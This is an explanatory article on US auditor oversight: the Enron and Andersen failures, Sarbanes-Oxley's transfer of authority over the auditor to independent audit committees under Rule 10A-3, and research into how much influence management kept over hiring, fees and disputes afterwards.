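# Auditor reporting to audit committees and mandatory disclosure of auditor disagreements

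## External audits and the problem of who the auditor answers to

An external audit is an examination of a company's financial statements by an accounting firm independent of the company. Public companies in the United States must have one every year. The accounting firm, called the external auditor, sometimes disagrees with management, the executives who run the company and prepare its accounts, especially the chief executive and the chief financial officer. US law supports the auditor in these disagreements in three ways. The auditor reports to a committee of independent directors, it must tell that committee about its disagreements with management, and the company must publicly disclose certain disagreements if the auditor resigns or is dismissed. Congress gave the committee its present authority in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and investigators found that its auditor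 had discussed serious doubts internally while approving the accounts every year.

### What an audit opinion is

Shareholders own a company but do not run it, and *The Audit Committee* (McGrane, 2009) gives that separation as the basic reason for audits. Shareholders learn how the company is doing mainly from financial statements, which managers write about their own performance. Managers have reasons to make their results look good, because poor results can cost them their jobs and their pay often depends on an earnings target.

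The auditor's staff test samples of transactions rather than rechecking every one, confirm balances with banks and customers, inspect inventory and question the estimates behind the figures, such as how much of its customers' debts the company will collect. The auditor then publishes its conclusion, the audit opinion, which takes one of four forms. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that, in the auditor's view, the financial statements are fair in all material respects under generally accepted accounting principles, the US accounting rules. "Material" means large or important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. A qualified opinion means that the statements are fair except for a stated matter, such as one wrongly valued asset. An adverse opinion means that errors are so widespread that the statements as a whole are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion,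 usually because it could not gather enough evidence to form one.

A listed company needs an acceptable audit opinion to file a proper annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies' disclosures in the US. The report must contain audited statements, and the SEC does not accept an adverse opinion or a disclaimer. It also generally does not accept an opinion that the auditor has qualified because the accounting is wrong. Without an acceptable opinion, the company may default on loans that require audited accounts, and its stock exchange can begin to delist its shares.

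In principle, then, the auditor has a veto, but it is too blunt to use easily. Many disputes are about whether an estimate is reasonable, or whether a new kind of transaction fits a rule written for an older one, and the auditor and management usually settle them by negotiation before the auditor issues an opinion. Investors who see a clean opinion cannot tell how hard the auditor argued or what the auditor let pass.

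### Who hires and who pays

The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and oversees the senior executives. The audit committee is the group of directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and its audit. The SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) provide oversight from outside the company. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 to set auditing standards and inspect the firms that audit public companies. Before then, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards.

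A company pays for its own audit, but the people who most need the audit to be honest are outside investors. Before 2002, management in practice usually chose the auditor, agreed the fee and decided when to look for another firm, even where the board formally approved the choice. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that carried out part of the 2002 reform, says that an auditor who sees management as an employer, with power over hiring, firing and pay, may lack the incentive to raise concerns and review the accounts objectively.

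An auditor who refuses an accounting treatment that the chief financial officer wants may lose the client's annual fee, while the benefit of the refusal goes to investors, who will probably never hear of it. The pressure is greater on the partner in charge of a very large account than on the firm, since that client may make up most of the partner's practice.

Auditors also have reason to resist pressure from a client, because a firm that signs false accounts risks lawsuits, sanctions, and the loss of its reputation and other clients. These risks do restrain auditors, and some defenders of the old arrangement thought they were enough. But damage to a firm's reputation is uncertain and may be years away, while an angry client can act this quarter.

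### The independent committee as a remedy

Long before 2002, regulators had considered remedying this problem by putting non-executive directors between the auditor and management. Banks and insurers had formed audit committees early in the twentieth century. The SEC took up the idea after its 1939 investigation of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company that had reported nonexistent inventories. According to McGrane, the commission suggested in December 1940 that directors who were not officers should nominate the auditor and arrange the details of its engagement.

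In 1972 the SEC recommended that all public companies form audit committees, but it did not require them to. In some lawsuits during the 1970s, it sought settlements that committed the defendant company to forming one. The New York Stock Exchange made an audit committee a condition of listing from 1977. The American Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which ran Nasdaq, did not do so until the late 1980s. These listing requirements were terms of a private contract between a company and the exchange, and no federal statute imposed them.

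The rules also did not specify what a committee should do. The Treadway Commission, a private body formally named the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, issued the first guidelines in 1987. It recommended at least three independent directors with continuing training in financial reporting, and periodic review of the auditor's independence. It also warned that merely forming a committee would not protect shareholders.

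In 1998 the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers sponsored the Blue Ribbon Committee, which issued ten recommendations in 1999. It wanted audit committee members to be able to read financial statements, and at least one to have accounting or financial management expertise. It also wanted audit committees to ask the auditor about the quality of the company's accounting as well as its acceptability, and to discuss disagreements between the auditor and management. In response, the exchanges tightened their listing rules and the SEC required companies to disclose more about their audit committees.

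So by 2000 a large American company was likely to have an audit committee with a respectable charter. Enron had one.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron began as a Houston pipeline and power company and became a trader of energy contracts. It reported over $100 billion in revenue for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms. The fullest account of communications between Andersen and Enron's directors is *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff interviewed 13 directors and obtained meeting minutes and Andersen's briefing papers.

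Enron's audit committee had accounting expertise. Its chairman, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of the Stanford business school, and another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant. The committee's charter, in wording close to the Blue Ribbon recommendations, required members to discuss with Andersen, the auditor, its judgements about the quality of Enron's accounting. The committee also offered Andersen time to speak without management present.

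The audit committee's independence was weaker than its credentials. Enron paid Wakeham $6,000 a month as a consultant on top of his director's fees, and the company and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, had given nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer centre whose president sat on the committee. The committee also had little contact with the auditor. Jaedicke rarely spoke to Andersen outside official meetings, and none of the other members the staff interviewed had ever telephoned the firm about Enron.

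Andersen did tell the committee that the accounting was risky. The Andersen team handed out a single page at a meeting in London on 7 February 1999. The meeting lasted about 90 minutes, and Lay and Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, also attended. The page listed areas of Enron's accounting, such as "highly structured transactions", and graded each high, medium or low for the judgement involved, the disclosure and the chance of a rule change. Every area had at least one "high". David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had written on his copy of the talking points that Andersen was "on board" with all the practices but that many "push limits". A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another partner at the meeting, later confirmed that Duncan had said this aloud.

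Andersen did not ask for any change. No director objected or asked for a second opinion. Similar briefings followed once or twice a year until 2001.

Accounts differ on what the directors took from these briefings. Jaedicke testified that he knew the transactions were innovative and high-risk but did not remember hearing that they pushed limits. When the committee asked Andersen in private how it felt about them, he said, "the usual expression was one of comfort". The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held that the directors had heard enough to act on. Robert Campbell, a former chairman of the oil company Sunoco, told the subcommittee he could not imagine auditors telling a board of high-risk practices and the board simply agreeing. The briefing papers better support the subcommittee's view. Still, the warning was easy to ignore, because Andersen told the committee that others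 might take a different view of the accounting when it was about to give that accounting a clean opinion itself.

Inside the firm Andersen's people wrote much more bluntly:

- In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, wrote to Duncan about a plan for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, to run a private fund that would trade with Enron. "Conflicts galore," he wrote, and he wondered why any director would approve it. Duncan replied that he agreed, and that he had made approval by the board a condition of Andersen's acceptance. The board approved the fund in June, in a meeting by telephone.
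- In its own client reviews for 1999 and 2000 Andersen put Enron in the "maximum" risk category. One comment read "Form over substance transactions".
- On 5 February 2001 fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client at all. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, the sums that Enron kept off its balance sheet, and earnings that someone present called "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep the client. A week later Andersen gave the audit committee another of its regular presentations.

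The directors told the Senate staff that they had not known of such misgivings, and none could recall Andersen objecting to any particular transaction. Enron was paying Andersen about $52 million a year, roughly $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. Some of that work had gone into designing the structures that the auditors then had to judge. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to management, he said no, and added that such an auditor "would not last very long".

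### The removal of Carl Bass

The case of Carl Bass gives some substance to Jaedicke's remark. Bass was a partner in Andersen's Professional Standards Group, an internal unit that Enron's auditors consulted on hard questions, and he kept giving unwelcome answers. On 18 December 1999, he told a colleague in Chicago that he had objected to Enron's use of one derivative to hedge another, according to documents released by congressional investigators (CNN/Money, 2002). "Derivatives cannot hedge derivatives for accounting purposes," he wrote. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and a hedge is a position that offsets a possible loss.) He also questioned a deal with the video chain Blockbuster on which Enron wanted to book a gain of $50 million. In the documents behind Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*, he complained that Enron's treatment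 of that deal prevailed anyway.

His most serious objections concerned the Raptors, four entities that Enron set up in 2000 to hedge its investments. A real hedge moves the risk of a loss to somebody else. In each Raptor, a fund that Fastow ran put in $30 million and took out about $40 million within six months, leaving little except claims on Enron's own shares. The Raptors therefore could not cover Enron's losses if its investments and its share price fell together, as they did. In early 2001 Enron wanted to treat the four entities as one, so that the two solvent Raptors could cover the losses of the two insolvent ones and Enron could avoid a $300 million loss in the first quarter.

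At Andersen's criminal trial in 2002, Neuhausen said that Bass and his colleague John Stewart had concluded that the rules required Enron to report the entities separately, but that Duncan's team disregarded the advice, according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*. Bass testified that the team then approved another method, which he also opposed.

In March 2001 Enron complained that Bass was too "cynical" about its transactions, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. One note from Andersen's files reads "Client sees need to replace Carl". According to Bass, Duncan appealed on his behalf, but Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, would not change his mind. Causey had worked at Andersen until 1991 and, according to the SEC complaint against him, had sold its audit services to Enron. Bass wrote that he was "perplexed" that Enron even knew Andersen had consulted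 him about the Raptors. The audit team also wrongly stated in some memos that he had supported aspects of the Raptor accounting, and corrected them only in the autumn.

The directors said they had not known that Enron had asked for Bass's removal or why Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had visited Enron's headquarters the month before. Investors had no way to learn of it either, because Enron had one partner replaced but did not change its auditor.

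That autumn Andersen reviewed the Raptors again and decided that Bass had been right. In October 2001 Enron closed them, took a charge of about $710 million against earnings, and cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion to correct a method that Andersen had advocated. Enron was bankrupt within two months.

Texas regulators later took away Bass's own accounting licence over Enron's 1997 and 1998 audits. Administrative judges had found that he and two colleagues "made serious mistakes in professional judgment", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas court rejects accountants' open meetings act claims*. The penalty astonished some accountants, and one retired professor told the Associated Press, in a story that CBS News carried, that Bass deserved a medal.

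Andersen has had defenders. Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at the firm, accused the Justice Department of giving misleading testimony and of never reviewing Andersen's audit workpapers. The criminal case was about the destruction of documents, not the quality of the audits. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy revoked its licence on 16 August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The damage to its reputation did punish Andersen after the fact, and its ruin is sometimes taken as proof that reputation disciplines auditors. But in February 2001, fourteen partners who understood the risk weighed it and kept Enron as a client.

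Franker reporting might not have saved Enron, since the directors had approved Fastow's fund knowing that he would be on both sides of its deals. But they would have found it much harder to ignore news that the auditor had debated dropping the company, or that executives had got rid of a critic, than a page of "highs". In its report of 8 July 2002, the subcommittee called for audit committees to hire and fire the auditor themselves, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them that power three weeks later.

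## How the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put audit committees in charge of the auditor

Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July 2002, makes the audit committee of a listed company directly responsible for the external auditor. Congress imposed this indirectly, by telling the SEC to make a rule within 270 days that would require stock exchanges to refuse to list any company whose audit committee did not meet the requirements. The SEC adopted that rule, Rule 10A-3, in April 2003.

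The exchanges had set conditions for audit committees since the 1970s, but those conditions now had to meet a federal minimum. Each exchange had to submit its rules to the SEC by July 2003. Most American companies had to comply by their 2004 annual meeting or 31 October 2004, whichever came first. Foreign and small companies had until 31 July 2005. An exchange may demand more than the minimum. Nasdaq companies, for example, follow the exchange's own Rule 5605, according to Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements*.

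### The committee's powers

Rule 10A-3 makes the audit committee responsible for the "appointment, compensation, retention and oversight" of the company's auditor (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*). This includes resolving disagreements between management and the auditor about financial reporting. The auditor must report directly to the committee.

Congress had listed appointment, compensation and oversight of the auditor as the committee's responsibilities. The SEC's rule adds retention, and the SEC explained that the authority to retain an auditor includes the authority to dismiss it. The committee also has the final say on the audit fee and the other terms of the engagement. A chief financial officer who is unhappy with the auditor can complain to the committee but cannot fire the firm or cut its fee.

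The SEC adopted this arrangement because it was concerned about auditors who see management as their employer. It reasoned that the auditor's interests would be closer to those of shareholders if the committee hired the auditor, evaluated its work and, when necessary, dismissed it. It was also concerned that investors who think the auditor depends on management will trust the accounts less, even if the audit is sound. The first argument depends on the committee wanting what shareholders want, so the rule also restricts who may serve on it.

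Rule 10A-3 does not define a disagreement or set a procedure for resolving one. Suppose a company expects its customers to default on 2 percent of what they owe, while the auditor thinks the evidence supports 4 percent. Before 2002 the chief financial officer and the audit partner would usually have bargained over the figure, and the directors might never have heard about it. Under the rule, the committee has the authority to settle the company's position. If it agrees with the auditor, it can press management to change the figure. If it agrees with management, the auditor must still decide which opinion to issue, but it has now made its case to the people who decide whether to reappoint it. The auditor's duty to report a dispute to the committee comes from a separate PCAOB standard, AS 1301.

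The SEC did not say how much of the work the committee must do itself. A few commenters, including the accounting firms Deloitte, Ernst & Young and PricewaterhouseCoopers, wanted the SEC to narrow the duty or specify which parts of oversight stayed with management. The SEC declined and left the matter to each committee's judgement. A committee that interviews several firms and negotiates the fee plainly complies. It is less clear whether a committee complies if it accepts the chief financial officer's preferred firm after a short discussion, and the rule contains no test to settle this.

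The rule also does not cover internal auditors, the employees who check a company's records and controls. The SEC asked whether audit committees should oversee them too. Most respondents opposed a requirement, and the SEC did not add one.

### The two tests of independence

Every member of the committee must be a director of the company and must pass two tests, one about money and one about control.

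The first test bars a member from accepting any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company or its subsidiaries, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. The ban covers indirect payments, including fees to the member's spouse, minor child or a child who shares the member's home. It also covers fees to a law firm, bank, consultancy or accounting firm that provides professional services to the company, if the member is a partner or executive officer of that firm. Several exchanges had allowed small payments, and companies and their advisers asked the SEC to do the same. The SEC refused because Congress had banned "any" such fee. It also thought a company could easily find another supplier if the sums were trivial.

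Lord Wakeham would have failed the federal independence test because Enron paid him consulting fees. The president of the cancer centre that had received gifts from Enron might well have passed, because the rule treats a payment to a member's organisation as an indirect fee only if the organisation provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services to the company. Accepting donations is not such a service, so any exclusion would have had to come from the exchanges' own rules.

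The second test bars an "affiliated person" of the company or a subsidiary. An affiliate is someone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. Control means the power to direct management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or other means. To spare companies a detailed inquiry in easy cases, the SEC added a safe harbour under which a person who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10 percent of any class of voting shares does not count as controlling the company. If a person owns more, the company must look at the facts. Some commenters feared that people would read the 10 percent figure as a ceiling, so the SEC stated in the rule that owning more does not automatically disqualify anyone.

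The affiliation test can keep a dominant shareholder off the audit committee, though that shareholder may have the most money at stake in honest accounts. The argument for exclusion is that a controlling owner often chooses the executives and may profit from dealings with the company at the expense of smaller shareholders.

Both tests concern current relationships. The federal rule alone would let a former executive join the committee soon after leaving the company and keep drawing a fixed pension, though the SEC expected the exchanges to add waiting periods. The SEC set no limit on directors' fees, so a member may depend heavily on income from the board seat. The tests do not cover whether a member understands accounting or is an old friend of the chief executive. They work best against conflicts that leave a record, such as a consulting contract.

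Before the Act, several exchanges let a company appoint a director who was not independent to its audit committee in "exceptional and limited circumstances", and investor groups worried that companies were using this exception too freely. The Act contained no such exception, and the SEC refused to create one or to consider waivers for individual relationships. If the exchange allows it, a member who loses independence for reasons outside their reasonable control may stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever is shorter. For example, a law firm partner could lose independence if the company bought a business that was already the firm's client.

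### Advisers, money and complaints

Rule 10A-3 gives the audit committee authority to engage its own lawyers and other advisers, because a committee that relies on management for all its information and advice can do little with the power to hire an auditor. The SEC had in mind cases where management has a conflict of interest or the committee needs an independent investigation of a question about the accounts. The committee may still consult the company's lawyers, and it does not have to hire outside advisers.

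The company must pay the auditor and the committee's advisers whatever the committee considers appropriate. The SEC worried that if management controlled these payments, both the committee and its advisers would be less willing to confront management. After the American Bar Association (ABA) and others pointed out that the proposal did not cover the committee's own costs, the SEC required companies to pay the committee's ordinary administrative expenses too. The SEC did not cap spending. Most commenters opposed a cap, arguing that the members' legal duties to the company and the rest of the board would prevent abuse.

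The company still pays the auditor, and the rule changes only who decides on the payment. This is an improvement if the committee is more willing than management to pay for a thorough audit, but the auditor still depends financially on the company it examines.

The committee must also set up procedures for receiving and handling complaints about accounting, internal controls and auditing. Employees must be able to raise these concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC explained that management might not report its own questionable practices and that employees might fear reprisals if they speak up. Another section of the Act protects employees who provide evidence of fraud.

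The SEC did not prescribe a telephone hotline or any other particular system. The commenters who wanted detailed requirements were mostly consultants and other firms that sold such services, along with some investors. Most others preferred to let a small company and a multinational design different procedures, and the SEC agreed. It rejected a suggestion to limit the channel to employees who work in financial reporting, so a warehouse worker who sees staff counting the same stock twice can also use it.

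### The threat of delisting

An exchange may not list, or continue to list, any security of a company that does not comply. The company must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer learns of a material breach. The exchange must give the company a chance to fix the problem before delisting it. The SEC thought that the exchanges' existing procedures, which included notice, a hearing and an appeal, would generally be enough. Some commenters wanted a deadline of 30 or 90 days, but the SEC let each exchange choose its own. It also decided not to make companies confirm their compliance regularly, although the New York and American stock exchanges told it that they already required such confirmations or intended to.

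Delisting is a severe sanction because it makes shares harder to sell and takes away an important way for the company to raise money. A company therefore has a strong incentive to replace a disqualified audit committee member quickly. But delisting also hurts the shareholders the rule protects, so an exchange has reason to use it only as a last resort. An adverse audit opinion has a similar drawback, since it is also too drastic for most disputes.

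The sanction therefore works better against some failures than others. An exchange can fairly easily show that a director accepted a consulting fee, or that the committee's charter does not give it authority over the auditor. It is much harder to show that a properly constituted committee let the chief financial officer make the decision. The PCAOB cannot fill this gap by inspecting committees. It can set requirements for the auditor but, as FM magazine's *New US auditing standard deems effective communication “integral”* points out, it has no jurisdiction over audit committees.

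One of those requirements is a partial substitute. Under the auditing standard published in the Federal Register (2012), an auditor that concludes the committee's oversight of financial reporting is ineffective must tell the full board in writing. This is hard for the auditor because the committee it must criticise sets its fee and decides whether to keep it.

### Rules for the accounting firm

Putting the committee in charge would achieve less if the auditor still had reasons to please management, such as a large consulting contract or the prospect of a job with the client. Other sections of the Act address these incentives. They bind the accounting firm directly and are enforced without the stock exchanges. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-2, which appears in Deloitte's *Reports Under Section 10A*, an auditor that breaches the SEC's corresponding independence requirements breaks the law.

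The Act bans an auditor from providing certain other services to a company while auditing it. The list in the U.S. Code covers:

- bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems
- valuations and actuarial work
- internal auditing on the company's behalf
- management and human resources functions
- investment banking, brokerage and investment advice
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

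The PCAOB may add to the Act's list of services that an auditor may not provide to an audit client. The ban exists largely because an auditor should not have to judge its own work. A firm that has valued a subsidiary for a client is unlikely to judge that valuation harshly.

The audit committee must approve in advance both the audit and any other service the auditor may still lawfully provide, such as tax advice. It may delegate approvals to one or more independent members, who report their decisions to the full committee at its next scheduled meeting. Small non-audit services are exempt from advance approval if the company did not recognise them as non-audit work when it engaged the auditor, they total no more than 5 percent of what it pays the auditor that year, and the committee approves them before the audit ends. The company must disclose to investors any non-audit service that the committee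 approves. Under the Act, Enron's committee would have had to consider in advance any of Andersen's consulting work that the law still allowed.

The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it may each serve the same client for at most five fiscal years in a row. The accounting firm itself can stay indefinitely. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* ordered only a study of whether companies should have to change firms. Rotation brings in a partner who is less attached to past decisions, but the new partner works for the same firm and shares its interest in keeping the client.

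Under the cooling-off rule, an accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in that company's audit during the year before the current audit began. A company that wants to hire one of its recent auditors for one of these jobs must either delay the appointment or find another audit firm. Richard Causey, the Enron executive who complained about Carl Bass, had left Andersen in 1991, so the one-year restriction would have made no difference to him by 2001.

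Section 303 of the Act, which the SEC implements through Rule 13b2-2, bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor. The ban covers conduct that the person knew, or should have known, could make the financial statements materially misleading if it succeeded. Ordinary argument about an estimate remains lawful. A request to remove a stubborn partner, like Enron's request about Bass, could fall within the ban, depending on what the executive knew and whether the resulting accounts could have misled investors.

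Most of these provisions apply more widely than Rule 10A-3. They cover the audit of any "issuer", which the U.S. Code defines to include companies that must file reports with the SEC even if no exchange lists their securities. If such a company has no separate audit committee, the law treats its whole board as the committee. The board must then approve the auditor's services in advance, but its members do not have to pass the independence tests.

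### Where the committee's authority ends

Rule 10A-3 applies only to companies with listed securities, whether shares or bonds. The SEC refused to exempt small companies, pointing out that fraud occurs in them too. Companies whose shares trade only through over-the-counter quotation systems are outside the rule because those systems publish dealers' prices but do not impose listing standards. Private companies with no listed securities are also outside the rule, however large they are.

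A newly listed company has a year to make its audit committee fully independent. Only one member has to be independent at listing, and a majority must be within 90 days. The SEC had proposed to exempt only one member, and only for 90 days, but most commenters found this too strict. Before a company goes public, its board often consists almost entirely of insiders and venture capital investors, and outsiders may hesitate to join while the share offering is still uncertain. The exemption covers only the independence tests, so the committee is responsible for the auditor from the start. However, a newly listed company may have its weakest committee when outside investors know least about the company. A company that uses the exemption must disclose this and assess whether it harms the committee's ability to act independently.

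The SEC adapted the rule for foreign companies to fit other systems of corporate law. German law, for example, gives employees seats on supervisory boards, and the SEC lets these employees serve on the audit committee if they are not executive officers, since they can act as a check on management. Companies in countries such as Japan and Italy may rely on a separate board of auditors if it excludes executives and meets certain other conditions.

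Some companies also ask shareholders to elect the auditor or ratify its appointment, by choice or because the law or the company's charter requires it. According to the instructions in the eCFR, Rule 10A-3 does not interfere with these votes, because it divides responsibility between the committee and management and does not take rights away from shareholders. If the company recommends an auditor to its shareholders, however, the committee must make the recommendation.

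The terms of an audit are set out in an engagement letter, which records the objective of the audit and the duties of the auditor and management. For a decade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the auditing standards still called for auditors to agree these terms with management. The PCAOB changed this in 2012 with *AS 1301*, which requires the auditor to reach an understanding with the audit committee, give it the engagement letter every year, and decline the work if the two cannot agree. Chris Smith of the accounting firm BDO told FM magazine that practice had moved ahead of the old standard years before.

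However, the committee does not have to sign the letter. The standard calls for the signature of the "appropriate party or parties" on the company's behalf, and if that is someone other than the committee, the auditor must make sure that the committee has accepted the terms. The standard does not specify an addressee, so an auditor may still address the letter to the chief executive and chief financial officer and have them sign it, even though the committee is legally responsible for hiring the firm.

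## How much influence management kept over the auditor

A signature on an engagement letter is poor evidence of who chose the auditor. According to Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the large accounting firms keep templates for letters signed by the audit committee chair and for letters signed by the chief executive and chief financial officer. Auditors often want management's signature in any case, because the letter records management's responsibility for the accounts and the company's internal controls.

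Section 301 gave the committee authority over the auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, but it is harder to establish who decides these matters in practice. The auditor still spends much of the year working with the finance staff and sees the committee only at intervals. Researchers have interviewed auditors and directors, followed a company while it chose a new audit firm, and searched records of appointments, fees and dismissals for signs of management influence.

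### What auditors told interviewers

*Corporate Governance and the Audit Process* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2002) drew on interviews with auditors in 1999 and 2000, before Enron collapsed. Auditors then met audit committees only two or three times a year, and often described the committee's role as passive and ritualistic.

In 2006 the same three researchers went back to auditors and interviewed 30 audit managers and partners from three of the Big Four, the accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) that audit most large American companies (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010, *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*). These auditors now met audit committees more than six times a year on average. They found the committees much more active and expert than before, with more power to do their job. They also relied more on what they knew of a company's governance when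 they planned an audit.

The answers were less encouraging about how much authority Congress had transferred to audit committees. Many auditors still saw management as a key driver of decisions to appoint or drop the audit firm, and some thought that chief executives had become more involved since the Act. About half said that discussions with the committee did not help resolve disputes with management. Often the auditor and management tried to settle a dispute before the committee heard of it. Cohen and colleagues concluded that at least some of the changes in governance "may have been more form than substance".

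The American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited* summarizes a more recent study, in which 21 American partners of Big Four firms, with an average of 26.8 years' experience, made much the same complaint in interviews. They thought audit committees were more diligent, independent and technically capable than in earlier eras, and they talked informally with committee chairs more often. Yet they perceived that the chief executive or chief financial officer often still had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor. Management and the auditor typically resolved contentious accounting questions before these reached the committee.

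The partners also described pressure from audit committees. Auditors must now describe in their public report the hardest judgements of the audit, which the PCAOB calls critical audit matters. This requirement has given auditors and committees more to discuss, but some committees have pushed to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. Auditors who answer to the committee instead of to management may therefore still face pressure to disclose less to investors.

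All these groups are small, and the researchers did not follow the same people, so the interviews cannot show at what share of companies management decides, or whether that share has fallen since 2006. The 2006 group also included audit managers, who have probably seen less than partners of how clients choose a firm. Auditors might also overstate management's power, because an executive's hostility is a comfortable explanation for losing a client.

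An auditor's belief about who controls its reappointment matters even if it is mistaken. The SEC's theory was that auditors would raise concerns more freely once they stopped seeing management as their employer. An auditor that expects the chief financial officer to decide on its reappointment still has a reason to give way to management, even if the audit committee would have defended it.

### What committee members told interviewers

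For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process* (2009), Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal interviewed 42 audit committee members of American public companies about six areas of the committee's work. Many members said they tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and avoided joining committees that existed only for show. In each area, however, the interviews suggested a mixture of real monitoring and ceremony.

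A later group of 22 experienced directors, interviewed by Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013) for *The Effectiveness of SOX Regulation*, was more positive about the Act. They thought its requirements on financial expertise and internal control had strengthened the committee as a monitor. However, the study found that management was actively involved in starting and administering the process of choosing an auditor. The directors also differed in how far their committees went in resolving accounting disputes, which the study attributed to different readings of the law.

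Auditors and directors both say that audit committees do more than they used to and that many disputes never reach the committee. They differ most over hiring. Cohen and colleagues compared their auditors' answers with what committee members had said and found that the two largely matched, except that the auditors said management had a major influence over appointing and dismissing the audit firm.

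The difference is unsurprising, because the law makes committee members directly responsible for choosing the auditor. A member who told an interviewer that the chief financial officer really made the choice would be admitting to a failure of duty. Auditors are more reliable on this point because they know whom they had to win over to get the work, though they may not see what happens when the committee meets without them.

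McGrane reports that the average time commitment of audit committee members rose by more than 50 percent. Earlier meetings often consisted of presentations by executives and internal auditors followed by scripted questions. Members now typically do extensive research beforehand and discuss the risks of different accounting methods. These changes make an informed decision possible, but a committee can still accept management's choice of firm.

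What a committee learns about its auditor also depends partly on management. Fiolleau, Pomeroy and McCracken (2022) argue that the way committees evaluate auditors, as described in earlier research, is set up to measure whether the audit partner can reach an alignment of views with management, "but not much else". A partner who argues with the chief financial officer does poorly on that measure. Some committees have since adopted evaluation forms with questions about the whole audit team. The answers can surprise the committee and lead to meaningful changes in who is assigned to the audit.

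### One company's choice of a new auditor

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013) avoided part of this problem in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?* by observing a company as it looked for an auditor. The company invited accounting firms to submit proposals after its audit partner rotated off the account. The audit committee had the legal authority to choose the auditor.

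Each audit firm tried to distinguish itself by repeatedly showing executives how responsive and committed it would be to them, and made much less effort with the audit committee. Management had significant control over the selection, and the committee delegated the appointment decision to management. The company changed audit firms.

The case shows how management can influence an auditor without threats, before any dispute arises. The firms competed to please the managers they expected to choose among them, and the winner had promised to be responsive to those managers before it began work. Partner rotation, which was meant to bring in someone less attached to the client, had given management the occasion for this competition.

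Fiolleau and colleagues studied only one company, so they could not say how common such delegation is. They also had no tender from before the reforms to compare with this one, and they did not establish that the new firm went on to do a weak audit. But the case does show that a committee with the legal power to choose the auditor does not always use that power.

### Signs of influence in company records

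Archival studies, which compare the filings and other records of many companies, can look for such influence more widely. Researchers cannot observe the negotiations, so they need public information that would differ if management were in control.

Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux, Lennox and Mauler, in a 2015 article in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, used executives' careers to study management's influence over the choice of auditor, since many finance chiefs start out at an accounting firm. They found that companies choosing an auditor after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act still favoured firms where their executives had worked, and they linked management's influence over the choice to weaker auditor independence afterwards.

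The first result has a possible innocent explanation. An executive's old firm may know the industry well, and the executive can judge its people better than a committee of outsiders, so a conscientious committee might agree to the appointment on its merits. That explanation fits less well with the finding about independence, although a study of this kind cannot rule out some other difference between the companies as the cause.

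Ties between the committee and the accounting firm seem less troubling. *Audit Committees Not Compromised by Big-Four Alumni*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, reports a study by Christensen, Omer, Shelley and Wong of a large sample of former Big Four partners who sat on audit committees. Companies with a committee member from their own auditor's firm paid lower audit fees, and their audits were no worse than other companies'. The researchers' explanation is that familiarity makes an audit more efficient. If both sets of results are right, the effect of these ties depends on whether the auditor's former colleague works in management or sits on the audit committee.

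*Who Makes the Decision?*, a dissertation on auditor selection, dismissal and pay after the Act, finds that chief executives tended to steer companies towards higher-quality auditors, while chief financial officers had the opposite effect. Chief executives who also chaired the board appeared to offset some of the chief financial officer's influence, although reformers usually regard combining the two roles as a sign of weak governance. But the same chief executives opposed changing the auditor when poor earnings quality called for more audit effort. The dissertation also offers some evidence that management pushes audit fees down.

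In a 2014 article in *The Accounting Review*, Beck and Mauldin studied who controlled fee negotiations during the recession of the late 2000s, when many companies pressed their auditors to charge less. Fee cuts were larger where the chief financial officer was more powerful and smaller where the audit committee was more powerful. Beck and Mauldin took this to mean that one side or the other tends to dominate the negotiation, rather than the two sharing the decision.

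All of those committees had the same legal authority over the fee, but the result varied with the finance chief's power. This suggests that the authority alone did not determine the result, though it also suggests that a strong committee can make real use of it. A smaller fee is only indirect evidence about the quality of the audit, because some of the companies may have been paying too much.

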